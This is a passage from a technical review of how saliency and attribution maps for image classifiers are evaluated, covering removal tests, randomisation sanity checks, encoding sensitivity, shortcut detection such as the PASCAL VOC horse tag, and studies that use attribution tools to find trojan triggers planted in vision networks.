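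$\text{EF}_0$ is the estimate for the intact video. Two independent batches of random replacements gave nearly the same results, with a reliability between 0.90 and 0.98.

A map might also be correct to highlight something outside the ventricle, if the model relies on it. Han and Kim therefore replaced the highlighted cells outside the ventricle as well. They found such reliance in only 3.3 per cent of cases for the transformer and 4.8 per cent for the convolutional network. Much more often, neither replacement made a difference.

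| | Transformer, adults | Convolutional network, adults | Convolutional network, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the ventricle, relative to chance | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.71 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to control | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Cases where neither replacement mattered | 62% | 13% | 17% |
| Overlap in those cases, relative to chance | 3.39 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| AUC of overlap as a predictor of reliance | 0.515 | 0.666 | 0.696 |

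For adults, the two models' overlap differs by 18 per cent, while their dependence on the ventricle differs by a factor of three. In cases where replacing the ventricle had no effect, the transformer's maps still marked it almost as strongly as in other cases. For a single patient, a map that highlights the ventricle is therefore poor evidence that the model used it. For the transformer, overlap predicted reliance no better than chance (last row).

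Han and Kim conclude that overlap ranks models correctly but understates the gap between them. Their results for 1,182 children contradict the claim about ranking, because the convolutional network had a higher overlap on children than on adults but depended less on the ventricle. The 18 per cent figure is also uncertain. Three transformers trained from different random starts had an average raw overlap of 0.497, which is 3.0 times the adult chance level of 0.164, not 3.55 times.

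The result also depended on how many frames Han and Kim altered. Replacing the ventricle in all 32 frames showed that the transformer uses it, but replacing it only in the two frames with an outline, the natural choice, did not. In the two-frame test, the transformer's estimate moved by 0.0173, against 0.0182 for the control region, a ratio of 0.95. In 95 per cent of cases neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region seemed to matter. This test alone would have suggested that the model ignores the ventricle, because the other 30 frames made up for the loss. Similarly, in the image with two white pixels, blacking out one changes nothing because the other is enough.

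The two models were tested with different attribution methods, Grad-CAM for the convolutional network and a transformer method for the other, so the low AUC of 0.515 may be due to the model, the method or both. A model that uses only the ventricle's position, not its structure, could also be counted as not using the ventricle. Han and Kim recommend the AUC partly because it varied eight times less than the overlap score across the three transformers. But the AUC was close to 0.5 for all three, and a score at chance level has little room to vary.

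The objection that deletion curves assume what they test, namely that the map's ranking is meaningful, is overstated, because a meaningless ranking does no better than a random one and so fails the test. The advantage of fixing a region in advance is that the measured reliance on that region does not depend on which map it is later compared with.

### Credit for suppressors

Removal tests measure reliance, so they reward a map for marking suppressors. Taking the wall pixel away from the classifier $x_1 - x_2$ lowers its accuracy from 100 to 84 per cent, and a map that ranks the wall above a truly irrelevant pixel gets a better deletion score for it. Wilming and colleagues derived the size of the effect for the best linear classifier. Setting the suppressor's weight to zero raises the mean squared error by

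$$w_1^2\,c^2\,\sigma_1^2$$

where $w_1$ is the weight of the informative pixel, $\sigma_1$ the standard deviation of its noise and $c$ the correlation of that noise with the suppressor. In the two-pixel example this is 1, compared with 2 for removing the fur pixel.

Haufe and colleagues list pixel flipping among the methods that assign importance to suppressor variables, so a good deletion score isn't evidence that the highlighted tissue is related to the disease.

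A good score also doesn't show that a map is specific to one classifier. Crawford and colleagues masked faces using maps from a second network that differed only in the random starting weights of its last layer. The first network's accuracy fell about as much as it did with its own maps. In most cases, it fell less with maps from networks that had been pretrained on a different image dataset.

### Maps trained on the test

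Schinagl and colleagues trained a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. Sorting pixels is a problem for such training, because a tiny change in a map's scores either leaves the order as it was or makes it jump, so there is no useful gradient. They replace the sorting with a smooth approximation, in which a region can be partly removed. The network then learns to minimise

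$$\mathcal{L} = \text{Deletion} - \text{Insertion}$$

plus a penalty on isolated peaks. Apart from the penalty and the approximation, this amounts to maximising the symmetric relevance gain.

For a vision transformer's predicted classes on ImageNet, the trained maps had a deletion score of 0.138 and an insertion score of 0.611. Three further optimisation steps on each test image improved these to 0.122 and 0.649, better than the 0.142 and 0.638 of the best competing method, TIS, which removes groups of patches from the transformer's input. However, TIS did better on two measures that the training had not targeted. Both multiply the photograph by the map, which darkens unmarked areas, and measure the change in the classifier's confidence. Confidence fell by an average of 11.2 per cent with TIS and 12.5 per cent with the trained maps, and it rose for 45.6 per cent of photographs with TIS and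 42.3 per cent with the trained maps. Schinagl and colleagues also report gains on ROAD and on a test of how well the maps match the outlines of objects.

A network trained to lower the deletion score may learn where the classifier is fragile instead of which pixels it uses as evidence. To prevent this, Schinagl and colleagues removed whole regions rather than single pixels during training and kept changing the size and position of the grid, so that the maps couldn't exploit quirks of individual pixels. They concede that deletion and insertion are only proxies for the quality of an explanation.

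For such maps, a good deletion score partly reflects successful training. More convincing evidence would come from a removal test with a kind of replacement not used in the training, or from regions that someone chose before seeing any map.

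## Testing whether the map reflects the trained model or only the image

Removal tests alter the image, but one can also keep the image, replace the classifier and compute the map again. If a network with random weights gives the same map as the trained one, the map shows nothing that the network learned, even if it outlines the object neatly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two checks based on this principle, one that randomises the network's weights and one that randomises the training labels.

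### Random weights and random labels

The weight check has four steps:

1. Compute the map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. After each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST and on pictures of clothes. Their measures of similarity between maps included rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, even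 when every weight was random.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several stages of randomization, and the absolute scores remained highly rank-correlated with the original ones. For signed scores, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Both methods multiply by the pixel's value, which randomising the weights doesn't change. Suppose a fifth of the pixels are white (1), the rest are black (0), and two networks have unrelated gradients drawn from a normal distribution. The signed products of gradient and pixel value are uncorrelated between the networks, but their absolute values have a correlation of 0.58 because every black pixel scores zero in both maps.

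The label check compares the maps of two networks of the same design, one trained on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels. The second network trains until it gets over 95 per cent of the training images right. It can do this only by memorising them, so it does no better than guessing on new images. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed between the two networks. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake them for legitimate maps.

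They used a very small network to explain why untrained networks can produce outlines. It applies one 3 by 3 filter across the image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds everything up. The gradient at pixel $p$ is then

$$g_p = \sum_{d} w_d\, a_{p+d}$$

where $d$ runs over the nine positions of the filter, $w_d$ is the filter's weight at that position, and $a$ is 1 for a ReLU that is on and 0 for one that is off. In a uniform area, all nine ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and some are off, and the gradient differs. This happens with random weights too, so the map resembles the output of an edge filter.

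### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

Researchers began to accept or reject attribution methods based on these checks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the outcome depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. An untrained network's map may mark the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, while a trained network's map marks it because the digit determines the class. Similar maps from the two networks therefore don't prove that the method ignores the network.

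In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use for the comparison. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the difference between maps over several tasks in which the same image could occur:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, P(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the map, $M_t$ the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ the untrained network. They designed tasks in which a trained network has to look at only part of the picture:

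- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell these from whole digits.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99 per cent accuracy.
- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the one from a particular group of classes determined the label. The network reached 77 per cent.

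In all three, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each gave clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks. In the last two, the trained networks' maps also marked the object that determined the label.

These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. But for an ordinary photograph of one centred object, a user still cannot tell from the map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak a basis for choosing between methods, since both methods pass it on suitable tasks.

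### Noise and surviving activations

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between the weight check and a second test. The second test blurs the patches that each map scores highest, here on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and measures the fall in the output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better on it than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. But guided backpropagation does badly on the weight check, where the gradient does well.

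They trace part of the contradiction to the similarity measure. One factor in SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Take two identical maps and add independent noise to each, as strong as the maps themselves. The factor falls from 1 to about a half, although the underlying maps are the same. A method with noisy maps can therefore appear to depend on the weights when it doesn't. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may account for some of their success.

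Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising only the top layers should change a faithful map to a limited extent. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no layer above them can respond to it either, so its score should be near zero before and after. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of units has activations at least ten times as strong as those of another group of equal size. If random weights give the strong group a positive total, the chance that the weak group's total is at least as large is at most about 3 per cent. Skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, can also limit the change. In ResNet-34, which has them, randomising a single layer left the class scores highly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should hardly change.

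They accept that a map should respond to the weights, but recommend using the check only to see whether randomisation changes the map, not to rank methods that pass. Their argument about surviving activations cannot justify a map that stays the same when the whole network is random, because no trained layers are left. In the original experiments, guided backpropagation's maps stayed nearly the same after full randomisation.

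### Revised checks

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revised versions of the weight check. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, and randomises the layers from the bottom up. With less noise in the maps, gradient-based methods did worse, and the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Noise therefore accounted for only a small part of the differences between methods.

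The second version drops the similarity measure. It sorts the scores of a map into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises when the whole network is random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the map of the trained network and $\hat e$ that of the random one. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to give a positive $q$, because a random network has less to explain. Of the ten methods tested, none was consistently best, and none produced maps as disordered as random scores. However, a histogram doesn't record where in the image the scores are. If randomisation moved every score to a different pixel, the two maps could highlight entirely different parts of the image and $q$ would still be 0.

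*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, a 2025 comparison on remote-sensing images, combines the entropy version with a check that leaves the network unchanged and compares the maps for two classes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the original procedure but omits SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) keeps SSIM and treats the check as one of several diagnostics. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which studies Earth system models instead of image classifiers, randomises all the weights at once with five random seeds. It also compares the maps with the input itself, which can reveal a method that mainly copies its input.

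The choice of similarity measure can reverse the result. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a transformer's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with its counterpart from a randomised network, which would suggest a clear failure, but the top 10 per cent of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about the chance level of 0.10. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose scores are all positive and fairly even. If the scores vary by a fifth of their mean, two unrelated maps have a cosine similarity of about 0.96.

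*FedXCrop* (2026) applied the weight check to a crop-disease classifier, using 40 images of apple plants. These are the average rank correlations with the original maps:

| Randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Top layer only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| And the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because its maps depend heavily on low-level image structure. But the correlation fell to 0.26 when the whole network was random, and it would have stayed high if the image alone determined the maps. The drop suggests that trained lower layers had kept the correlation high, as Binder and colleagues would predict.

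Passing the check proves little, because a program that draws new random scores for every network would also pass. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the weight and label checks necessary but not sufficient.

### Scores that depend on how the file stores colour

Some maps change even when the classifier's behaviour doesn't. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated this by adding the same array of numbers $m$ to every image and correcting for it in the first layer. A unit there computes $w \cdot x + b$. If the new image is $x' = x + m$ and the new bias is $b' = b - w \cdot m$, then

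$$w \cdot x' + b' = w \cdot x + w \cdot m + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b$$

The two networks give the same output and gradient for every picture, but gradient times input changes from $x_i g_i$ to $(x_i + m_i)\,g_i$.

The network used in the test classified MNIST digits with 98.3 per cent accuracy. In the usual encoding, black is 0 and white is 1, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives the black background a score of zero, and only the digit can appear on the map. Subtracting 1 from every pixel makes black −1 and white 0, so the white strokes score zero and only the rest of the image can appear. Layer-wise relevance propagation, and integrated gradients with a reference of zeros, also gave different maps for the two encodings. The maps from the gradient, guided backpropagation, PatternNet and PatternAttribution did not change. SmoothGrad is sensitive to the shift if the method it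 averages is.

Integrated gradients produces different maps for the two encodings because an array of zeros is a black picture in one and a white picture in the other, so the method compares the digit with different references. Using the darkest value in the dataset as the reference fixes this for a uniform shift, but not for a shift by a checkerboard pattern, which then appears in the map. The maps would agree if one also added the checkerboard to the reference image. The method is therefore consistent if the reference is the same picture in both encodings, but users who leave the reference at a software default may not know which picture that is.

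### Networks that did and did not learn a watermark

Comparing a trained network with one that has random weights is an extreme test. In *Feature salience*, Clark and colleagues instead compared trained networks that differed in how a watermark was related to the class in their training data. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats had a pale, translucent logo and text across the top. In the balanced version, half of each class had the mark, and in the third version none did. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five splits of the data and five sets of starting weights.

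The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) as a percentage. Here, AUROC is the chance that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No marks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The confounded networks had learned the shortcut, since their score fell by 13 points when the mark became uninformative. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three test sets.

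Clark and colleagues then took every test photograph with and without the mark and computed its maps with five methods. They divided the average absolute score in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. A value of 1 means that the area gets no special attention, and a value of 2 means that its pixels score twice the average. For photographs with the mark, the means over cats and dogs were:

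| Map | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.32 |
| Relevance propagation, epsilon | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.25 |
| Relevance propagation, alpha-beta | 2.03 | 1.70 | 3.03 |

Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients between reference images and the photograph. Without the mark, the same area scored between about 1.0 and 1.2 in all these cases. An edge filter, which uses no network, gave 1.69 with the mark and 1.06 without it. The highest scores came from networks trained on images without the mark. Placing the mark at random positions gave similar results.

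Across all three kinds of network, the presence of the mark in the photograph explained between 45 per cent (deconvolution) and 67 per cent (epsilon rule) of the variance in relative importance. Whether the mark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous structures in the test image drive the maps, largely regardless of what the model has learned.

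### Inverted colours and lightness

To find out whether brightness or edges mattered more, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted encoding, in which 0 is the lightest colour and 1 the darkest. The pictures look the same, and the newly trained networks classified them about as well as the earlier networks had. But the watermark now lowered the relative importance of its area for Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule. It did the same for integrated gradients, except in networks trained without marks, where there was no visible shift. For deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule, the watermark still raised the area's relative importance.

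Multiplication by the pixel value can account for the reversal. Suppose the mark brightens a grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.9 and the average gradient keeps the same size. With a reference of zeros, the score rises by 80 per cent. The same pixel goes from 0.5 to 0.1 in the inverted encoding, and the score falls by 80 per cent. The watermark is equally conspicuous in both encodings, so conspicuity can't explain the reversal. Clark and colleagues also infer that raw pixel values matter more than edges here, but they count high pixel values as a form of salience. Separating pixel value from conspicuity is clearer, because only pixel value depends on how the file encodes the picture.

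The same distinction applies to their second study, in which networks classified 30,000 photographs as animals or vehicles. The input had channels for hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. In the confounded version, half of the animal pictures were darker and half of the vehicle pictures were lighter. In the balanced version, darker and lighter pictures were equally common in both classes. The AUROC of networks trained on the confounded version fell from 96.8 to 64.3 per cent on balanced data, so these networks relied heavily on lightness.

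Clark and colleagues measured how much of the attribution went to the lightness channel. For every method except deconvolution, the amount was higher in brightened photographs and lower in darkened ones, regardless of the training data. Those methods all use the pixel's value in the score, while deconvolution does not multiply by it. Deconvolution gave the lightness channel more importance in altered photographs only when the network had learned the shortcut, as a map that reflects the model should. The study is good evidence that scores follow stored pixel values, but it is weak evidence about conspicuity because brightening a whole photograph doesn't make any one part of it stand out.

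### Reliance on the watermark in each photograph

The figure of 2 to 3 per cent understates the influence of training, because half of the images in that calculation have no watermark and the difference between marked and unmarked images accounts for most of the variance. The published means and standard errors allow the same calculation for marked images alone. Among these images, the difference between confounded and balanced training explains about 10 per cent of the variance for deconvolution, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP, 15 per cent for the epsilon rule and 19 per cent for the alpha-beta rule, which is still too little to identify a shortcut from one map.

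Training without marks had a larger effect, explaining up to 33 per cent of the variance when compared with balanced training, so the maps do depend on the model. The direction of the effect is also plausible. Networks trained without the mark did worse when it appeared, which suggests that their outputs responded to it, so a faithful map should highlight it. Balanced networks had learned to cope with the mark, and their maps gave it the least importance. However, the confounded networks lost the most accuracy when the mark became uninformative, yet their maps gave it only the second-highest importance.

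AUROC can't show whether the maps reflect the model or only the image, because it describes a whole test set. If the watermark lowered the dog score by the same amount in every photograph, the ranking of the photographs would stay the same even though every output had changed. Clark and colleagues did not report how much the watermark changed the output for each photograph. They had each photograph with and without the watermark, so they could have compared the change in output with the change in the map. If the maps highlighted the watermark just as strongly where the output barely changed, that would be much better evidence that they follow the image instead of the model.

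Using absolute scores may also have hidden a difference between the networks. The mark should count consistently towards "dog" in a confounded network, while its contributions could have either sign in a balanced one, so signed scores for the dog output might have separated the two better. Adebayo and colleagues had found that the signs of integrated gradients respond to the weights when the absolute values do not.

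All the networks had the same convolutional design. The methods ran with default settings and, where they needed a reference, used an image of zeros. Clark and colleagues defend the defaults by arguing that users normally have no correct answers to tune against. That is a fair reason to treat the test as a picture of common practice, but other references or architectures could give different results.

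The maps highlighted the watermark for networks from all three settings, including those trained on data where it carried no information about the class. A highlighted watermark is therefore not evidence that it was informative in training, whether or not the maps were faithful. To support the broader claim that the maps are largely independent of the model, the experiment would also need to measure how much the networks relied on the watermark.

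### Image, classifier and method in mammography

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) measured reliance separately for each image and combined it with other controls. Dense breast tissue can hide tumours on a mammogram because it looks white, as many tumours do. Jaheen asked whether maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts and, if so, whether the image, the classifier or the attribution method is responsible. The study covers 1,345 views of malignant lesions, three network designs, and maps from Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion.

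Grad-CAM's peak fell on or within 5 mm of the lesion in 44 per cent of dense views and 58 per cent of the others. A random peak would have done slightly better in dense breasts, so chance doesn't explain the gap. A second score compares the lesion with the rest of the breast:

$$\lambda = \log_2 \frac{\text{mean attribution inside the lesion}}{\text{mean attribution in the rest of the breast}}$$

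Each unit, or bit, is a factor of two. The average for dense breasts was lower by 0.86 bits with Grad-CAM, 0.62 with integrated gradients and 1.27 with occlusion. Jaheen used these controls to look for the cause:

| Control | Possible cause it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A map of small bright spots, made from the image alone | Lesions in dense breasts are less conspicuous | 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts |
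| Networks with random weights | The method or architecture creates the gap without training | No gap |
| Filling in the lesion and, for comparison, similar regions elsewhere | Classifiers rely less on lesions in dense breasts | Less reliance in dense breasts |
| Removing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring pixels first | Maps are less faithful in dense breasts | No significant gap after adjusting for the kinds of cases |

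The gap in the image-only map shows that the image matters. All three methods had larger gaps than that map, but after correction for multiple tests the difference was significant only for occlusion. The result for random networks is also less decisive than it looks, because their maps may rarely find a lesion in any breast, which would leave little room to do worse in dense ones. The lower reliance on lesions is more direct evidence that the classifiers contribute to the gap. It narrowly held up after adjustment for the kinds of cases, in an analysis that Jaheen labels exploratory.

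Much of the gap arose because dense breasts had more calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), which scored 1.81 bits lower than solid masses. Calcifications made up 59 per cent of the lesions in dense breasts and 32 per cent in the others. After adjustment for lesion type, size and similar factors, the gap was 0.15 bits for Grad-CAM and 0.56 for occlusion, while integrated gradients did slightly better in dense breasts. Only the occlusion gap was significant, and most of it came from one of the three network designs. When Jaheen let the effects of these factors differ between methods, all three gaps were about 0.2 bits and none was significant, so there is little reason to blame a particular attribution method.

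The adjustment may remove too much, because dense tissue could affect which kinds of lesions radiologists find. Every image also contains a lesion that a radiologist outlined, so the results don't cover cancers that dense tissue hid completely.

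## Using maps to look for shortcuts in a classifier

The source tag on the PASCAL VOC horse photographs is the best-known shortcut that researchers have found with attribution maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers that seemed equally good at recognising horses. One was a deep network, trained on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC, with an average precision of 81.6 per cent. The other, with 80.5 per cent, was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local texture in a long list of numbers and applies a linear classifier to it. Testing didn't reveal the shortcut because the test photographs had the tags too.

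### Evidence from the maps and evidence from the edits

Layer-wise relevance propagation gave very different maps for the two classifiers. The high scores were on the horse and rider for the deep network, but mostly on the tag in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. This suggested that the Fisher vector classifier was relying on the tag, but confirming it required tests with edited images.

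When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". These edits show directly that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, but only for the few images the study presents.

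Across the whole test set, the Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in photographs with the tag than in photographs without it, while the deep network did about equally well on both. On its own, this comparison is weaker evidence than the edits, because the tagged photographs came from one horse-themed website and may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Clustering the maps of a whole dataset

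Nobody can study thousands of maps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute a map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it. Record the links in a matrix $W$, with 1 for a link and 0 for none.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of $L = D - W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each map. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. In real data, a few values near zero followed by a jump suggest that many nearly separate groups.
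5. Look at some maps and photographs from each group.

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, this produced four groups. One group had high scores on the horse and rider, and another had them on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. The other two had high scores on the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate the tagged ones. The tagged maps probably formed two groups because the method compares maps position by position, and the tag lands in different cells when upright and wide maps are shrunk to the same square. A shortcut that could appear anywhere in the image would be harder to find this way.

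SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the deep network, the classifier that had looked sound on horses. The network needed square images, so the software had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. In one group of aeroplane maps, the high scores were on the padding at the top and bottom, which was usually plain blue sky. The researchers had inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye and missed this. When they made the images square in other ways, the average aeroplane score of aeroplane photographs fell every time, most of all when random noise filled the border. Adding plain sky-blue borders to photographs of other things raised their average aeroplane score.

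The hurdles are a less certain case. Both classifiers found more of the horses in photographs with hurdles, but the deep network's maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that this network does not use the hurdles and does better on these photographs because of the jumping horse's pose. That conclusion rests on the maps, and removing the hurdles from the photographs would test it.

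### Shortcuts that the user does not know about

In the horse example, anyone could see the tag once the map pointed to it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether maps help a user who has no idea what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In each training set they added a signal to the images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to that class, and counted how many changed to it:

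$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{label of } x^{+} = c \;\big|\; \text{label of } x \neq c\big)$$

Here $x$ is an image without the signal, $x^{+}$ the same image with it, and $c$ the class that had the signal in training. A network counted as spurious if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They then compared each network's maps with an ideal map that marks only the signal, using the structural similarity index (SSIM). The results for images with the hospital tag were:

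| Map | Hands, spurious network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, spurious network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the maps matched the tag about as well when the network ignored the tag as when it relied on it. For hands, the maps made it easier to tell the two kinds of network apart, but a user with only one network has nothing to compare its map with. No method reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

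Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who had not been told about possible shortcuts, the median rating of a spurious network was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, so the maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. The median with SmoothGrad was also 3 among people who had been warned about shortcuts. TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user names, was the only method that brought the median down to 2, and it did so only among people who had been warned.

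Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the similarity measure, SSIM. In a test with simple drawn shapes and a stripe as the shortcut, noise maps scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map, while perfect maps scored 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues had reported values near zero for random images. The results may differ because of how the maps were scaled, since SSIM contains a small constant that pushes the result towards 1 when the attribution scores are small. The values in the table are therefore hard to interpret in absolute terms.

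Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without, then trained another classifier to tell from a map which kind of network it came from. On maps from networks it had not seen, this classifier was right 80 per cent of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83 per cent for a stripe and 72 per cent for noise over the whole image. Maps therefore contain information about shortcuts that people often can't see. But the classifier learned from 140 networks whose type was known, with the same shortcut as in the test, so it can't help a user who has one network and an unknown shortcut.

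### Triggers planted in a network

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used trojans, which are shortcuts planted on purpose. They altered a small share of the ImageNet training images so that a chosen trigger would lead to a chosen wrong label. The network labelled photographs of any subject "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time when a smiley emoji was added, and labelled photographs of red wolves "goose" 92 per cent of the time when a strawberry was added. Other triggers were textures over the whole image, such as wood grain, or ordinary objects, such as a fork.

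They tested 16 attribution methods only on images containing pasted patches, the easiest kind of trigger to locate. For 100 images and two networks, they calculated the correlation between each map and the outline of the patch. Only occlusion consistently scored higher than an edge filter. The gradient, LIME and three other methods scored modestly higher on average. The measure is strict, because a network may recognise a smiley from its eyes alone, and an accurate map would then leave the rest of the patch blank. Even so, the results are poor given how heavily the network's prediction depends on the patch in these images.

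Attribution maps can't help a user find a trigger if the user has no images that contain it. Casper and colleagues tested nine tools that instead generate new images to make the classifier give a chosen label. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. No single tool led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none worked for textures. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which reused these trojans, gives 49 per cent as the rate to beat.

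### Comparing ranked regions across three networks

OSCAR, a method from *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), can test for a suspected shortcut attribute, such as a patient's sex, across a whole dataset. It compares the network under test with a baseline trained for the same task on data in which the attribute is balanced across the classes, and with a network trained to predict the attribute. The method divides every map into the same regions, ranks the regions within each image by mean score, and takes each region's median rank over all test images. The resulting lists of ranks are $R^T$ for the network under test, $R^A$ for the attribute network and $R^B$ for the baseline.

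Two networks may rank regions alike merely because both look at the face or the chest. OSCAR therefore predicts $R^T$ and $R^A$ from $R^B$ with a straight line, and correlates what is left over:

$$\rho = \text{Corr}\big(R^T - \hat R^T,\; R^A - \hat R^A\big)$$

A high value means that, relative to the baseline, the tested network tends to put more weight on the regions that reveal the attribute. The p-value comes from a permutation test that shuffles the regions 10,000 times.

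Achara and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. Of the 10,000 training images, 9,950 showed either a blond woman or a man who was not blond. They built similar links between sex and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and between sex and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans. When they raised the share of training images that broke the link to 40 per cent, the correlation became negative for faces and fell towards zero for chest X-rays. Accuracy in the group the networks classified least accurately rose as the share of these images increased, so the partial correlation follows the strength of the shortcut.

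The p-values are less convincing because shuffling treats neighbouring regions as independent. Blocks of 16 by 16 pixels divide a face into 196 regions, but the Grad-CAM maps for ResNet-50, one of the two network designs, have only 49 cells at that image size.

An intervention gives better evidence that the regions matter. Achara and colleagues weighted the network's internal features, turning them down in regions that OSCAR linked to the attribute and up in regions linked to the task. For faces, ResNet-50's accuracy in its worst group rose from 21 to 75 per cent. When they shifted the same weights to the wrong places, it averaged 21 per cent. The other design improved from 17 to 38 per cent, compared with 27 per cent with shifted weights. For chest X-rays the effects were small, and one network got slightly worse, perhaps because the attribute's visible signs are spread over the whole chest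 and there is no single region to turn down.

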